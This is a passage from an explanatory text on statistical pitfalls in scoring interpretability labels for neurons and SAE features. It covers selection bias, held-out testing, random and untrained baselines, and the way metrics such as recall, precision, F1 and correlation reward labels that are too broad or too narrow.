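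The wording of the label is a third kind of freedom, because a vague label fits almost anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) prints a random sample of SAE features with labels written by a language model. One label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". In the three examples printed with it, the feature is active on the letters "lat" in a web address for the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. The label is hard to refute, but it misses the letters "lat" that the examples share.

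### Do hand-picked units do better?

Borowski and colleagues checked whether hand-picking units had inflated the apparent value of synthesised images. Their first experiment included 36 units chosen at random and nine chosen because their images looked easy to interpret. Seven of the nine came from the gallery in *Feature Visualization*, and the researchers picked the other two from layers the gallery didn't cover.

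Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for either photographs (*p* = .59) or synthesised images (*p* = .18). A *p*-value of .59 means that if hand-picking made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear 59% of the time. In an appendix, Borowski and colleagues analysed both kinds of image together and found that the advantage was significant (*p* = .035). They conclude that any effect is small.

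The study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for hand-picked units. For each kind of image, ten participants each judged every unit once, which gives 90 answers for hand-picked units and 360 for random ones. With synthesised images, overall accuracy was 82%. A rough calculation that treats the answers as independent suggests that a true advantage of 5 percentage points would have reached significance only about a fifth of the time, and that an advantage of about 10 points would have been needed for an 80% chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because units differ in difficulty and only nine were hand-picked. With photographs, participants were right 92% of the time, so hand-picking could hardly have added more than 8 points.

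The two groups also differed in that all nine hand-picked units came from the same one of four parallel branches in the network's modules, while the random units came from all four. The task was to choose between extreme photographs, and people do well at that for most units. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of hand-picking on that task, but weak evidence about how often hand-picked units have several meanings. Selection can matter when it reflects real differences between units, as it did when Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's program chose them.

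### The best of ten million correlations

A program that searches for labels also selects, and on a much larger scale. It might compare 10,000 neurons with 1,000 candidate concepts on 1,000 inputs. For each of the 10 million pairs, it would calculate the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept, then report the highest correlation.

If no neuron has anything to do with any concept, the correlation for a given pair will be zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. The highest of the 10 million will be much further from zero. The share of a bell curve that lies more than *z* standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly like *e*^(−*z*²/2). With *N* pairs, we can expect about one to exceed *z* when *N* × *e*^(−*z*²/2) = 1, which gives *z* = √(2 ln *N*). One standard deviation is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs, so

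highest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln *N* / *n*) = √(2 × 16.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.18.

The approximation is slightly too high, since a more exact calculation puts the typical maximum at about 0.17. The maximum exceeds 0.18 only about 6% of the time, so 0.18 is a reasonable cut-off. The cut-off depends far more on the number of inputs than on the number of pairs. Ten times as many pairs would raise it only to 0.19, while ten times as many inputs would lower it to 0.06.

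The program would also find a label for every neuron. The best match among 1,000 unrelated concepts typically has a correlation of about 0.10 with a given neuron. Someone who doesn't know how many concepts the program tried may mistake this for a weak but real relationship.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but neurons in the same layer often respond to similar things, and concepts such as "dog" and "puppy" overlap. These dependencies reduce the effective number of comparisons, which lowers the maximum, but not by much. If the 10 million pairs were equivalent to only 100,000 independent ones, the formula would still give 0.15.

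It also assumes the inputs are independent, and this assumption matters more. A thousand tokens from a few dozen articles share subjects and styles, so they provide less information than a thousand tokens from different articles. If they are equivalent to only 250 independent inputs, the figure doubles to 0.36.

The assumption most likely to fail is that chance correlations follow a bell curve, because many neurons are active on very few inputs and many concepts are rare. In an extreme case, every neuron is active, equally strongly, on exactly two of the 1,000 inputs, and every concept is present in exactly two. There are 499,500 ways to choose two inputs from 1,000, so about 20 of the 10 million neuron-concept pairs would match perfectly by chance, and a correlation of 1.0 would not be evidence that a neuron detects a concept.

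### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

Holding out some of the data removes this bias:

1. Before the search, divide the 1,000 inputs at random into two halves.
2. Search all 10 million pairs on the first half and choose the pair with the highest correlation.
3. Calculate the correlation for that pair on the second half, and report only this figure.

By luck alone, the chosen pair will have a correlation of about 0.25 on the first half, higher than before because there are only 500 inputs. The second half wasn't used to choose the pair, so if the neuron and concept are unrelated, their correlation there will average zero and will lie between −0.09 and 0.09 in 95% of cases. If their true correlation is 0.3, the correlation on the second half will average 0.3.

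The same method works for labels that people write. A researcher can write a label from the top examples in one half of a dataset, then check it on the other half.

The halves need to be separate, with all the text from one article in the same half and near-identical photographs kept together. The researcher also has to account for any further selection. If 100 pairs are tested on the second half, the best will reach about 0.11 by chance. Because both halves come from the same dataset, success on the second half doesn't show that the label would hold on another one. For example, the label for the supposed song-title neuron in BERT failed to hold on another dataset.

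Neuroscientists had a similar debate about brain scans. In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised what they called "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to select a brain region and to measure the effect they selected it for. Correcting for the number of comparisons can show that a correlation exists, but its size will still tend to be too large if researchers report it from the data they searched.

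*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an earlier study that was meant as a warning. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

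The paper recreates the salmon experiment with an untrained version of BERT that had random weights. It measures how strongly components of the network's activations correlate with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and marks those with *p* below .05. About one unrelated component in 20 would pass by chance. According to the paper, the usual corrections should remove these results.

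In a second result, a simple classifier trained on the same random network's activations did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen. This isn't due to chance, because an untrained network's activations still depend on the words it receives, and some words are more common in favourable reviews. Holding out data therefore doesn't remove the effect, and a researcher needs a different comparison to find out what training added.

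### What each baseline rules out

A baseline repeats the whole procedure with one ingredient removed. The ingredient determines what the comparison can show.

| Baseline | What it removes | What real neurons rule out by doing better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between inputs and concepts | Luck, including the luck of a wide search |
| Random directions | Any special role for single neurons | That an arbitrary direction would look just as meaningful |
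| Rotated layer | The same, for a complete set of directions | That the layer's information is enough, whichever directions one examines |
| Untrained network | Everything the network learned | That the data, the network's design and the labelling method are enough |

To use shuffled labels, a researcher keeps the activations as they are, randomly reassigns the concept annotations among the inputs, repeats the entire search and records the best score. Doing this 1,000 times shows how high the best score gets by luck. The method automatically accounts for overlapping neurons, similar concepts and rare activations, so it is safer than the formula. If the inputs come in groups, such as articles, the shuffling has to preserve those groups. The researcher must also record the best score from each entire search, because comparing the winning pair only with shuffled versions of itself would ignore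 the other 9,999,999 pairs.

A neuron can pass this test without having learned anything, as the random BERT illustrates. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with them shows what training adds beyond the effects of the network's design and the method of analysis. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) likewise warns that randomising how a model is trained tests a different hypothesis from randomising how its output is matched to the data.

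### Why random directions and rotation seem to disagree

The two early studies that disagreed about random directions used different methods. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2014) compared top images, while *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used the NetDissect program.

Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, replacing its neurons with an equal number of new units. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the new units all lie at right angles to one another. Rotation loses no information, because the reverse rotation restores the original activations. If the next layer applied the reverse rotation, the network would classify every image exactly as before. But fewer of the rotated units matched a concept. So the layer's information alone can't explain how many of its neurons have labels, a finding that Hu and colleagues summarise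 by calling unit interpretability "basis-dependent". (Researchers also use rotation as a baseline when they ask whether two networks share neurons.)

Szegedy and colleagues can still be right that random directions look about as meaningful as neurons, because the two methods depend on different parts of the ranking. Consider a layer in which one neuron responds only to dogs and another only to cars, and each neuron's activations on its own subject are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Now take the direction

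0.8 × dog neuron + 0.6 × car neuron.

The direction reaches 8 on dogs but never exceeds 6 on cars, so its top images all show dogs, like the dog neuron's. But if the dataset contains equal numbers of dogs and cars, the photographs on which the direction exceeds 3 will be about 56% dogs and 44% cars, while those on which the dog neuron exceeds 3 will all be dogs.

Someone who compared only the top images would find the direction as meaningful as the neuron. NetDissect uses far more of a unit's strong activations than a person could look through, so it is more likely to detect the mixture. The same explanation may apply to the random directions in BERT, which annotators judged only by their top ten sentences.

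The two studies also used different networks, which could account for some of the disagreement. NetDissect tests only for the concepts on its list, so a rotated unit that responded consistently to something unlisted would count as uninterpretable. The rotation result is evidence that neurons match listed concepts more often than other directions do, but it doesn't show that most neurons have a single meaning.

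### Labels for untrained networks

La Rosa and colleagues' labelling search and the automated forced choice both gave positive results in untrained image networks as well as trained ones. Heap and colleagues compared SAE features from trained and untrained language models, using Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters.

They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In one version they also replaced the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network, and in another they kept the trained embeddings. A third version was the model as it was before training. They then trained SAEs on each version, usually on 100 million tokens of text, and picked 100 features at random from each SAE.

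A language model wrote a label for each feature. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by the probability that a correctly marked passage would rank above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. A control that used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred scored close to 0.5. So the labelling method can fail, but it can also succeed without a trained network. Unlike the control, the random networks had a consistent representation for each token.

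The printed features suggest that an untrained network can score so well because a feature that responds to one token is easy to predict, even when its label gives it too much meaning. One feature was active on "papers" in passages about abrasive papers, essays and a driver's documents. Its label said the word referred to written documents, although the passage with the highest activation was about abrasive papers. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

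Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens, using entropy, which is zero if a feature responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. This difference did not show up in the average score, but it is the strongest evidence in the study that training produced more abstract features.

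A label can be accurate even for a feature of an untrained network. If a feature is active only on "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is a good label for it. The baseline shows only that an accurate label is not enough to conclude that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, found that interpretability scores separated trained from random networks in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues reply that their own random versions of small models also scored relatively low, and that the gap narrowed as models grew. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs revealed considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess transformers than in random ones. They argue that chess may be a poor guide to language, where individual words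 already correspond to rare and meaningful concepts.

Later work by Gerasimov and colleagues gives another reason not to rely on average scores. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and compared features that recurred in nearly every run with rare features that recurred in almost none. The recurring features included 4.5 times as many with perfect interpretability scores. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for rare features and 11% of those for recurring ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels. Recurrence is evidence that a feature isn't an accident of one SAE's starting values, but it can't replace the untrained baseline, because features that respond to single tokens might recur in an untrained network too.

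### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is on a given input, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature contributes when the SAE rebuilds the layer's activations. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

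- one with the decoder's directions fixed at random values;
- one with the encoder's weights fixed at random values, so that training could change only the thresholds at which features become active and the decoder;
- one whose decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

According to the abstract, these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, with an interpretability score of 0.87 against 0.90. (The main text gives 0.88.) The scores measure how well a language model classified 100 passages using a label it had written from up to 15 top examples. Half of the passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.50.

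The table gives the other results for one type of SAE, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features. "One-feature accuracy" is how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. "Editing" measures how well the features can be used to change one fact, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Variation reconstructed | One-feature accuracy | Editing |
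|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The abstract's figures for interpretability and editing come from the baseline whose directions could move slightly, while its figure for one-feature accuracy (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAE) comes from the baseline with fixed directions. Choosing the best baseline for each measure is also a form of selection, and it favours the baselines. Across three layers in two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for one-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 for editing. However, each comparison used only three training runs.

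The SAE with the high interpretability score is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training pushes it towards, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction lying close enough to reach a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a similarity of 0.6 might be enough for a feature to respond to the concept, and training could also adjust the encoder freely.

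For labels, the more relevant baseline is the SAE with the random encoder, because a label describes when a feature is active and the encoder determines that. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. This result is much weaker than the headline comparison, but 30% of 73,728 features would be about 22,000, so researchers could still fill a paper with convincing examples by selecting from them. The examples that Korznikov and colleagues print from their restricted SAEs include features labelled as expressions of future events and deadlines, and as words for kindness.

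## Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one?

Researchers who label thousands of neurons can't read every label, so they rely on a score to pick out the good ones. OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, introduced the best-known scoring method for language models. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it as follows:

1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
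2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 only the label and some texts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This is called simulation. Its advantage is that a label has to predict something to score well, not just sound plausible. OpenAI also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, in case GPT-4 was writing labels that only GPT-4 could use.

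The result depends on the texts in step 3. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also used top-and-random sampling, which mixes texts that activate the neuron strongly with texts drawn at random. Even with this sampling, the average score in layer 10 was only 0.147. OpenAI then searched the same layer for directions that would score well and reached an average of 0.718. However, a search for high scores will also find directions that score well because of any weakness in the scoring.

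In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, roughly 0.6% of the total. OpenAI's own summary gives only "over 1,000". A user would be most likely to trust these high-scoring labels.

### Testing the highest-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these labels at random and tested each one in two ways. To find inputs that fit the label but leave the neuron inactive, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. To find activations that the label doesn't cover, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the activating words fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

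Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on about a third of the words that fitted their labels. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the activations in the test were on words that didn't fit. Some examples:

| Label | Fits and activates | Fits but does not activate | Activates but does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | Part of a sentence about Philadelphia |
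| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | Part of a sentence about a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | Part of a sentence about a doorknob |

The test counts any activation above zero, so a label that describes only a neuron's strong activations loses recall for every weak one it misses. Recall also depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains, so the figure doesn't mean that labels miss half of all activations in ordinary text. Precision doesn't depend on that mix, and 0.64 is low for labels from the top 0.6%.

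Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores from OpenAI's method did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are often weak over such a narrow range. Still, a user could not have found the more accurate labels by raising the minimum score.

Huang and colleagues also asked how much the labels help in choosing neurons. They trained a simple classifier to detect a label's concept from the activations of several neurons in a layer, chosen either at random or because their labels were closest in meaning to the concept. They measured detection with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when detection is perfect.

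| Number of neurons | Chosen by label | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The label clearly helps in picking a single neuron, but with 16 neurons it adds only 0.04, because the information is spread so widely that almost any 16 neurons contain most of it.

The other half of the study tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's activation on the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 to the second prompt.

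Swapping a single neuron never changed the answer in this way, so Huang and colleagues swapped groups of them. They chose broad concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 labels. For each concept they ranked a layer's neurons by the scores of the relevant labels and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. On most tasks this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons, and only the neurons labelled as responding to numbers did better.

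The network did contain the right neurons. Swapping neurons had a much larger effect when the researchers picked them by how well their activations matched the relevant words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. This comparison somewhat favours the matched neurons, because the researchers used the test prompts to choose them.

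The precision and recall figures are stronger evidence against the labels than the swaps are. OpenAI's labels don't describe the neurons' effects on the output, so the swaps don't show that the labels misdescribe what activates the neurons.

### How a wrong label gets a high score

According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI calculated each score on only ten texts, five with top activations and five random ones. In their example, a neuron activates only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about every "2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is only about 0.5%. When none does, the label can get a perfect score.

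*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores by writing them all in terms of the same two lists of numbers. The activation vector, *a*, contains the neuron's activation on every input in the probing dataset. The concept vector, *c*, records whether each input fits the label, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, and sometimes values in between, such as the share of raters who said yes. A good label's concept vector closely matches the activation vector.

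Many scores first turn the activations into 1s and 0s too, by choosing a threshold for "active". Every input then falls into one of four groups:

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Fits the label** | *H* (hits) | *F* (false alarms) |
| **Does not fit** | *M* (misses) | *N* (neither) |

The common scores combine the sizes of these groups:

- Recall = *H* / (*H* + *M*)
- Precision = *H* / (*H* + *F*)
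- F1 = 2*H* / (2*H* + *F* + *M*)
- Intersection over union = *H* / (*H* + *F* + *M*)
- Accuracy = (*H* + *N*) / (*H* + *F* + *M* + *N*)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. It ranks labels in the same order as intersection over union (IoU), which NetDissect uses, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Correlation doesn't need a threshold. With *n* inputs, it is

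(1/*n*) × Σ (*a*ᵢ − mean of *a*)(*c*ᵢ − mean of *c*) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*꜀),

where *σ*ₐ and *σ*꜀ are the standard deviations of the two lists. It is high when the inputs that fit the label are also the ones with unusually high activations.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate the differences with a neuron that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three. (The F1 column follows from the formula.)

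| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

If a neuron detects pets, the label "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" or "cat" scores as well as "pet" on precision. IoU and F1 give the highest score to "pet". Asking people whether a neuron's top images fit its label, perhaps the most common kind of evaluation, measures only recall, so even a label such as "things" would get full marks.

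### Damaging a correct label on purpose

If a score is any good, it should fall when someone makes a correct label worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this into two tests:

- In the **missing-labels test**, they change a random half of the 1s in the concept vector to 0. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.
- In the **extra-labels test**, they change enough random 0s to 1s to double the number of 1s. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

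They ran the tests on neurons from image classifiers and from two versions of GPT-2, in eight settings altogether, and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. The table gives averages for some of the scores. "Mean activation difference" is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on those that don't. "AUC" is the probability that an input that activates the neuron fits the label better than an input that doesn't activate it, with ties counting as half.

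| Score | Detects labels that are too narrow | Detects labels that are too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

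Recall's 0% follows from its definition, since adding inputs to a label can never reduce the share of activations that the label covers. Removing 1s at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so precision falls by chance about half the time. Its 45.7% therefore doesn't mean that it catches nearly half of the narrow labels.

The 60.3% for top-and-random sampling is an average of two very different results. In the two settings with bird photographs, each concept appeared in at least 5% of the images, and the score fell for 93% and 94% of the neurons. In the other six settings it fell for only 45% to 51%, no better than chance. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found the same pattern with simulated neurons that matched their labels exactly. When the neuron was active on 10% of inputs, top-and-random sampling detected a label that was twice as broad as the correct one 93% of the time. That rate dropped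 to 23% at 1% of inputs and 3% at 0.1%.

Five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over every possible threshold on the concept vector. Cosine similarity is fragile because it is correlation without subtracting the averages. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to, cosine similarity lost almost all its ability to identify the right labels.

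### A rare concept, worked through

To see why rare concepts cause so much trouble, suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens are about dogs, and that a neuron has an activation of 1 on those tokens and 0 on the rest. Another 19,000 tokens are about other animals, so the label "animals" fits 20,000 tokens. The label "poodles" fits 100 of the dog tokens.

| Score | "Dogs" | "Animals" | "Poodles" |
|---|---|---|---|
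| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.990 | 0.55 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The label "animals" is wrong about 19 of every 20 tokens it fits, but its accuracy is 98.1% because 980,000 tokens, the vast majority, are unrelated to animals and don't activate the neuron, so they count as correct. AUC is high for much the same reason. F1 and intersection over union are low because they leave those tokens out. Correlation includes them but is also low, because it measures the match relative to how much the two lists vary.

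Now suppose the researcher calculates the correlation for "animals" on only the 25 tokens with the highest activations and 25 random ones. The top 25 are all about dogs, so the label fits them all. Each random token has a 1.9% chance of being about another animal, so the chance that none of the 25 random tokens is about one is 0.981²⁵, or about 62%. In that case, the label predicts this sample perfectly and the correlation is 1. If one random token is about another animal, which happens about 30% of the time, the correlation is still 0.96. The correlation on the whole dataset is 0.22.

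Half of the tokens in the sample activate the neuron, but only one in 1,000 does in the dataset. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that weighting the examples can correct for this, but 25 random tokens are still too few. Each random token would stand for 40,000 tokens in the dataset, so the estimated precision of "animals" would be 1 if the sample contained no other animals and about 0.02 if it contained one.

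Sampling from the inputs that fit the label is much more efficient. If you drew 25 of the 20,000 tokens about animals, only one or two would activate the neuron, and the error would be obvious. Huang and colleagues' first set of sentences worked this way, so it exposed errors that ten texts from ordinary prose had missed.

### Making new inputs that fit the label

Researchers can also generate inputs that fit a label, as Bouanani and colleagues did with pictures. In *CoSy* (2024), Kopf and colleagues generate images from a label and compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images, using the mean activation difference and a version of AUC. *Automated Interpretability* describes a similar method for text, where a language model writes passages that fit the label. The score is how many standard deviations higher the neuron's activation is on these passages than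 on unrelated text.

The same class notes describe how the developers of MAIA, a program that labels image neurons by running its own experiments, compared its labels with those from an older program and from people. For each of a neuron's three labels, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. Another copy of GPT-4 then read all 42 prompts and, for each label, chose the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron if that label was right. If a label is good, the neuron should respond strongly to images from the first seven prompts and weakly to images from the other seven. But a label's score depends partly on the two competing labels, because GPT-4 wrote 28 of the 42 prompts from them.

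Generated inputs are good for detecting labels that are too broad. If the dog neuron were labeled "animals", most of the generated pictures would leave it inactive. Generated inputs are bad for detecting labels that are too narrow, such as "poodles", because every picture of a poodle would activate the neuron. Comparing the generated pictures with ordinary images hardly helps. In the example above, the 900 activations on other dogs raise the comparison group's average by only 0.0009, so "poodles" still has a mean activation difference of 0.999.

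Oikarinen, Yan and Weng explain this as missing labels in the concept vector. The method counts an image as fitting the label only if the generator made it from that label, even though other images may show the same thing. When the neuron responds to one of those other images, a score such as F1 would wrongly count the response against the label. Researchers therefore use scores that ignore responses to images counted as not fitting, but these scores also ignore responses to images that the label really doesn't fit. This may also be why the contrastive images in Bouanani and colleagues' study raised activations on generated pictures while barely improving the correlation on real ones.

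The score also depends on which examples the generator writes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes that a model asked to write examples for a feature may miss some contexts where the feature is active. Given the label "stop", it might keep writing "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

One remedy is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, then combine them into F1, as Huang and colleagues did. Another is to have a separate model judge whether each image, real or generated, fits the label, instead of assuming that only the generated ones do.

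### Asking people about more than the top images

Correlation and F1 require judgements about inputs throughout the dataset, so most studies with human raters used recall instead. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the number of judgements by choosing images more cleverly, but they also had to deal with raters' mistakes. They compared paid workers' answers with the dataset's own categories and estimated that 13% of the answers were wrong.

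When raters have an error rate of 13%, most of their positive labels for a rare concept can be false. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, which is typical for an ImageNet category. If three people check every image and the majority decides, about 4.6% of the decisions will be wrong, assuming the errors are independent and equally likely on every image. That gives about 2,300 false positives and 48 true positives. A neuron that matched the concept perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.14 with these labels. Real raters would probably do better, because few people confuse very different objects, but many false positives would remain.

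Oikarinen and colleagues therefore replaced the majority vote with the probability that an image fits the label, given its votes. If 1% of images fit the label and each rater is wrong 13% of the time, an image with three yes votes out of three has about a 75% chance of fitting, while an image with two has only about a 6% chance. A majority vote would count both as a definite yes. This method needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy.

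Instead of giving every image a starting probability of 1%, Oikarinen and colleagues also tried setting it with SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a piece of text. This makes better use of a small budget, but the result then depends partly on SigLIP's estimates.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) shows the effect of that opinion in a larger comparison. People rated labels from five automatic methods for 100 random neurons in each of two image networks. For each label, three people rated each of 180 images, at a cost of about $2.20 per label. The table gives the average correlation between the labels and the activations.

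| Labelling method | ResNet-50, 1% starting point replaced by 5% | ResNet-50, SigLIP starting point | ViT-B-16, 5% | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (one concept) | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT (one concept) | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

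Linear Explanations, the method from Oikarinen and Weng's earlier work, comes first in every column. However, it also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so a score that relies partly on SigLIP may favour it. With the same 5% starting point for every image, its lead was statistically significant over the other three methods, but not over CLIP-Dissect in either network (*p* = .06 and .43).

The low correlations matter at least as much as the ranking. Even the best average correlation, 0.245, means a label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activations. The correlations are low partly because the raters made errors and partly because each label is limited to one concept.

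Oikarinen also checked when human ratings are worth paying for. On the five neurons used to test the sampling method, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. SigLIP alone was the cheapest accurate method for up to 100 ratings, a mixture of SigLIP and people for 100 to 1,000, and people alone beyond that. Models are likely to do worse on neurons with vaguer concepts.

### Language models as judges

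For SAE features, a common alternative to simulation is to ask a language model yes-or-no questions. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and their labels, uses one version of this for its *eleuther_fuzz* score. The model gets a label and a passage with some tokens highlighted, and predicts whether those tokens should activate the feature. The passages that activate the feature come from across its activation range, which avoids the problem of looking only at the strongest activations. In the other passages, the highlighted tokens are random.

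Random tokens are easy to reject. Suppose the judge assesses the label "animals" for the neuron that responds only to dogs, and always recognizes whether a token is about an animal. It will correctly accept every highlighted token about dogs, and will wrongly accept a random token only when it happens to be about another animal, which is 1.9% of the time. If half of the passages are of each kind, the judge will be right about 99% of the time. The high scores that Heap and colleagues found for features of untrained networks came from a similar task.

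EleutherAI acknowledges that such methods are "biased toward recall" and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It adds that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific. Harder counterexamples would help. For the label "animals", these would be passages about cats and horses that don't activate the neuron, much like the contrastive images that distinguished "spider web" from "spider".

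Labels that are too broad occur in practice. OpenAI's list of contributions to the GPT-2 project credits one researcher with first noticing that the labels were "overly broad".

### What can go wrong with a good score

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng describe their two tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a score that fails is unreliable by itself but one that passes may have other faults. For instance, the tests use random extra labels, but real labels aren't wrong at random. The researchers also tried replacing the random labels with the next broader category in a standard dictionary of concepts, so a label for one breed might become a label for a group of breeds. Every score that had passed still passed, and every score that had failed still failed. Some results changed considerably, though the researchers call them "essentially identical". In one image classifier, top-and-random sampling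 detected 70% of the broader categories, compared with 47% of the random labels.

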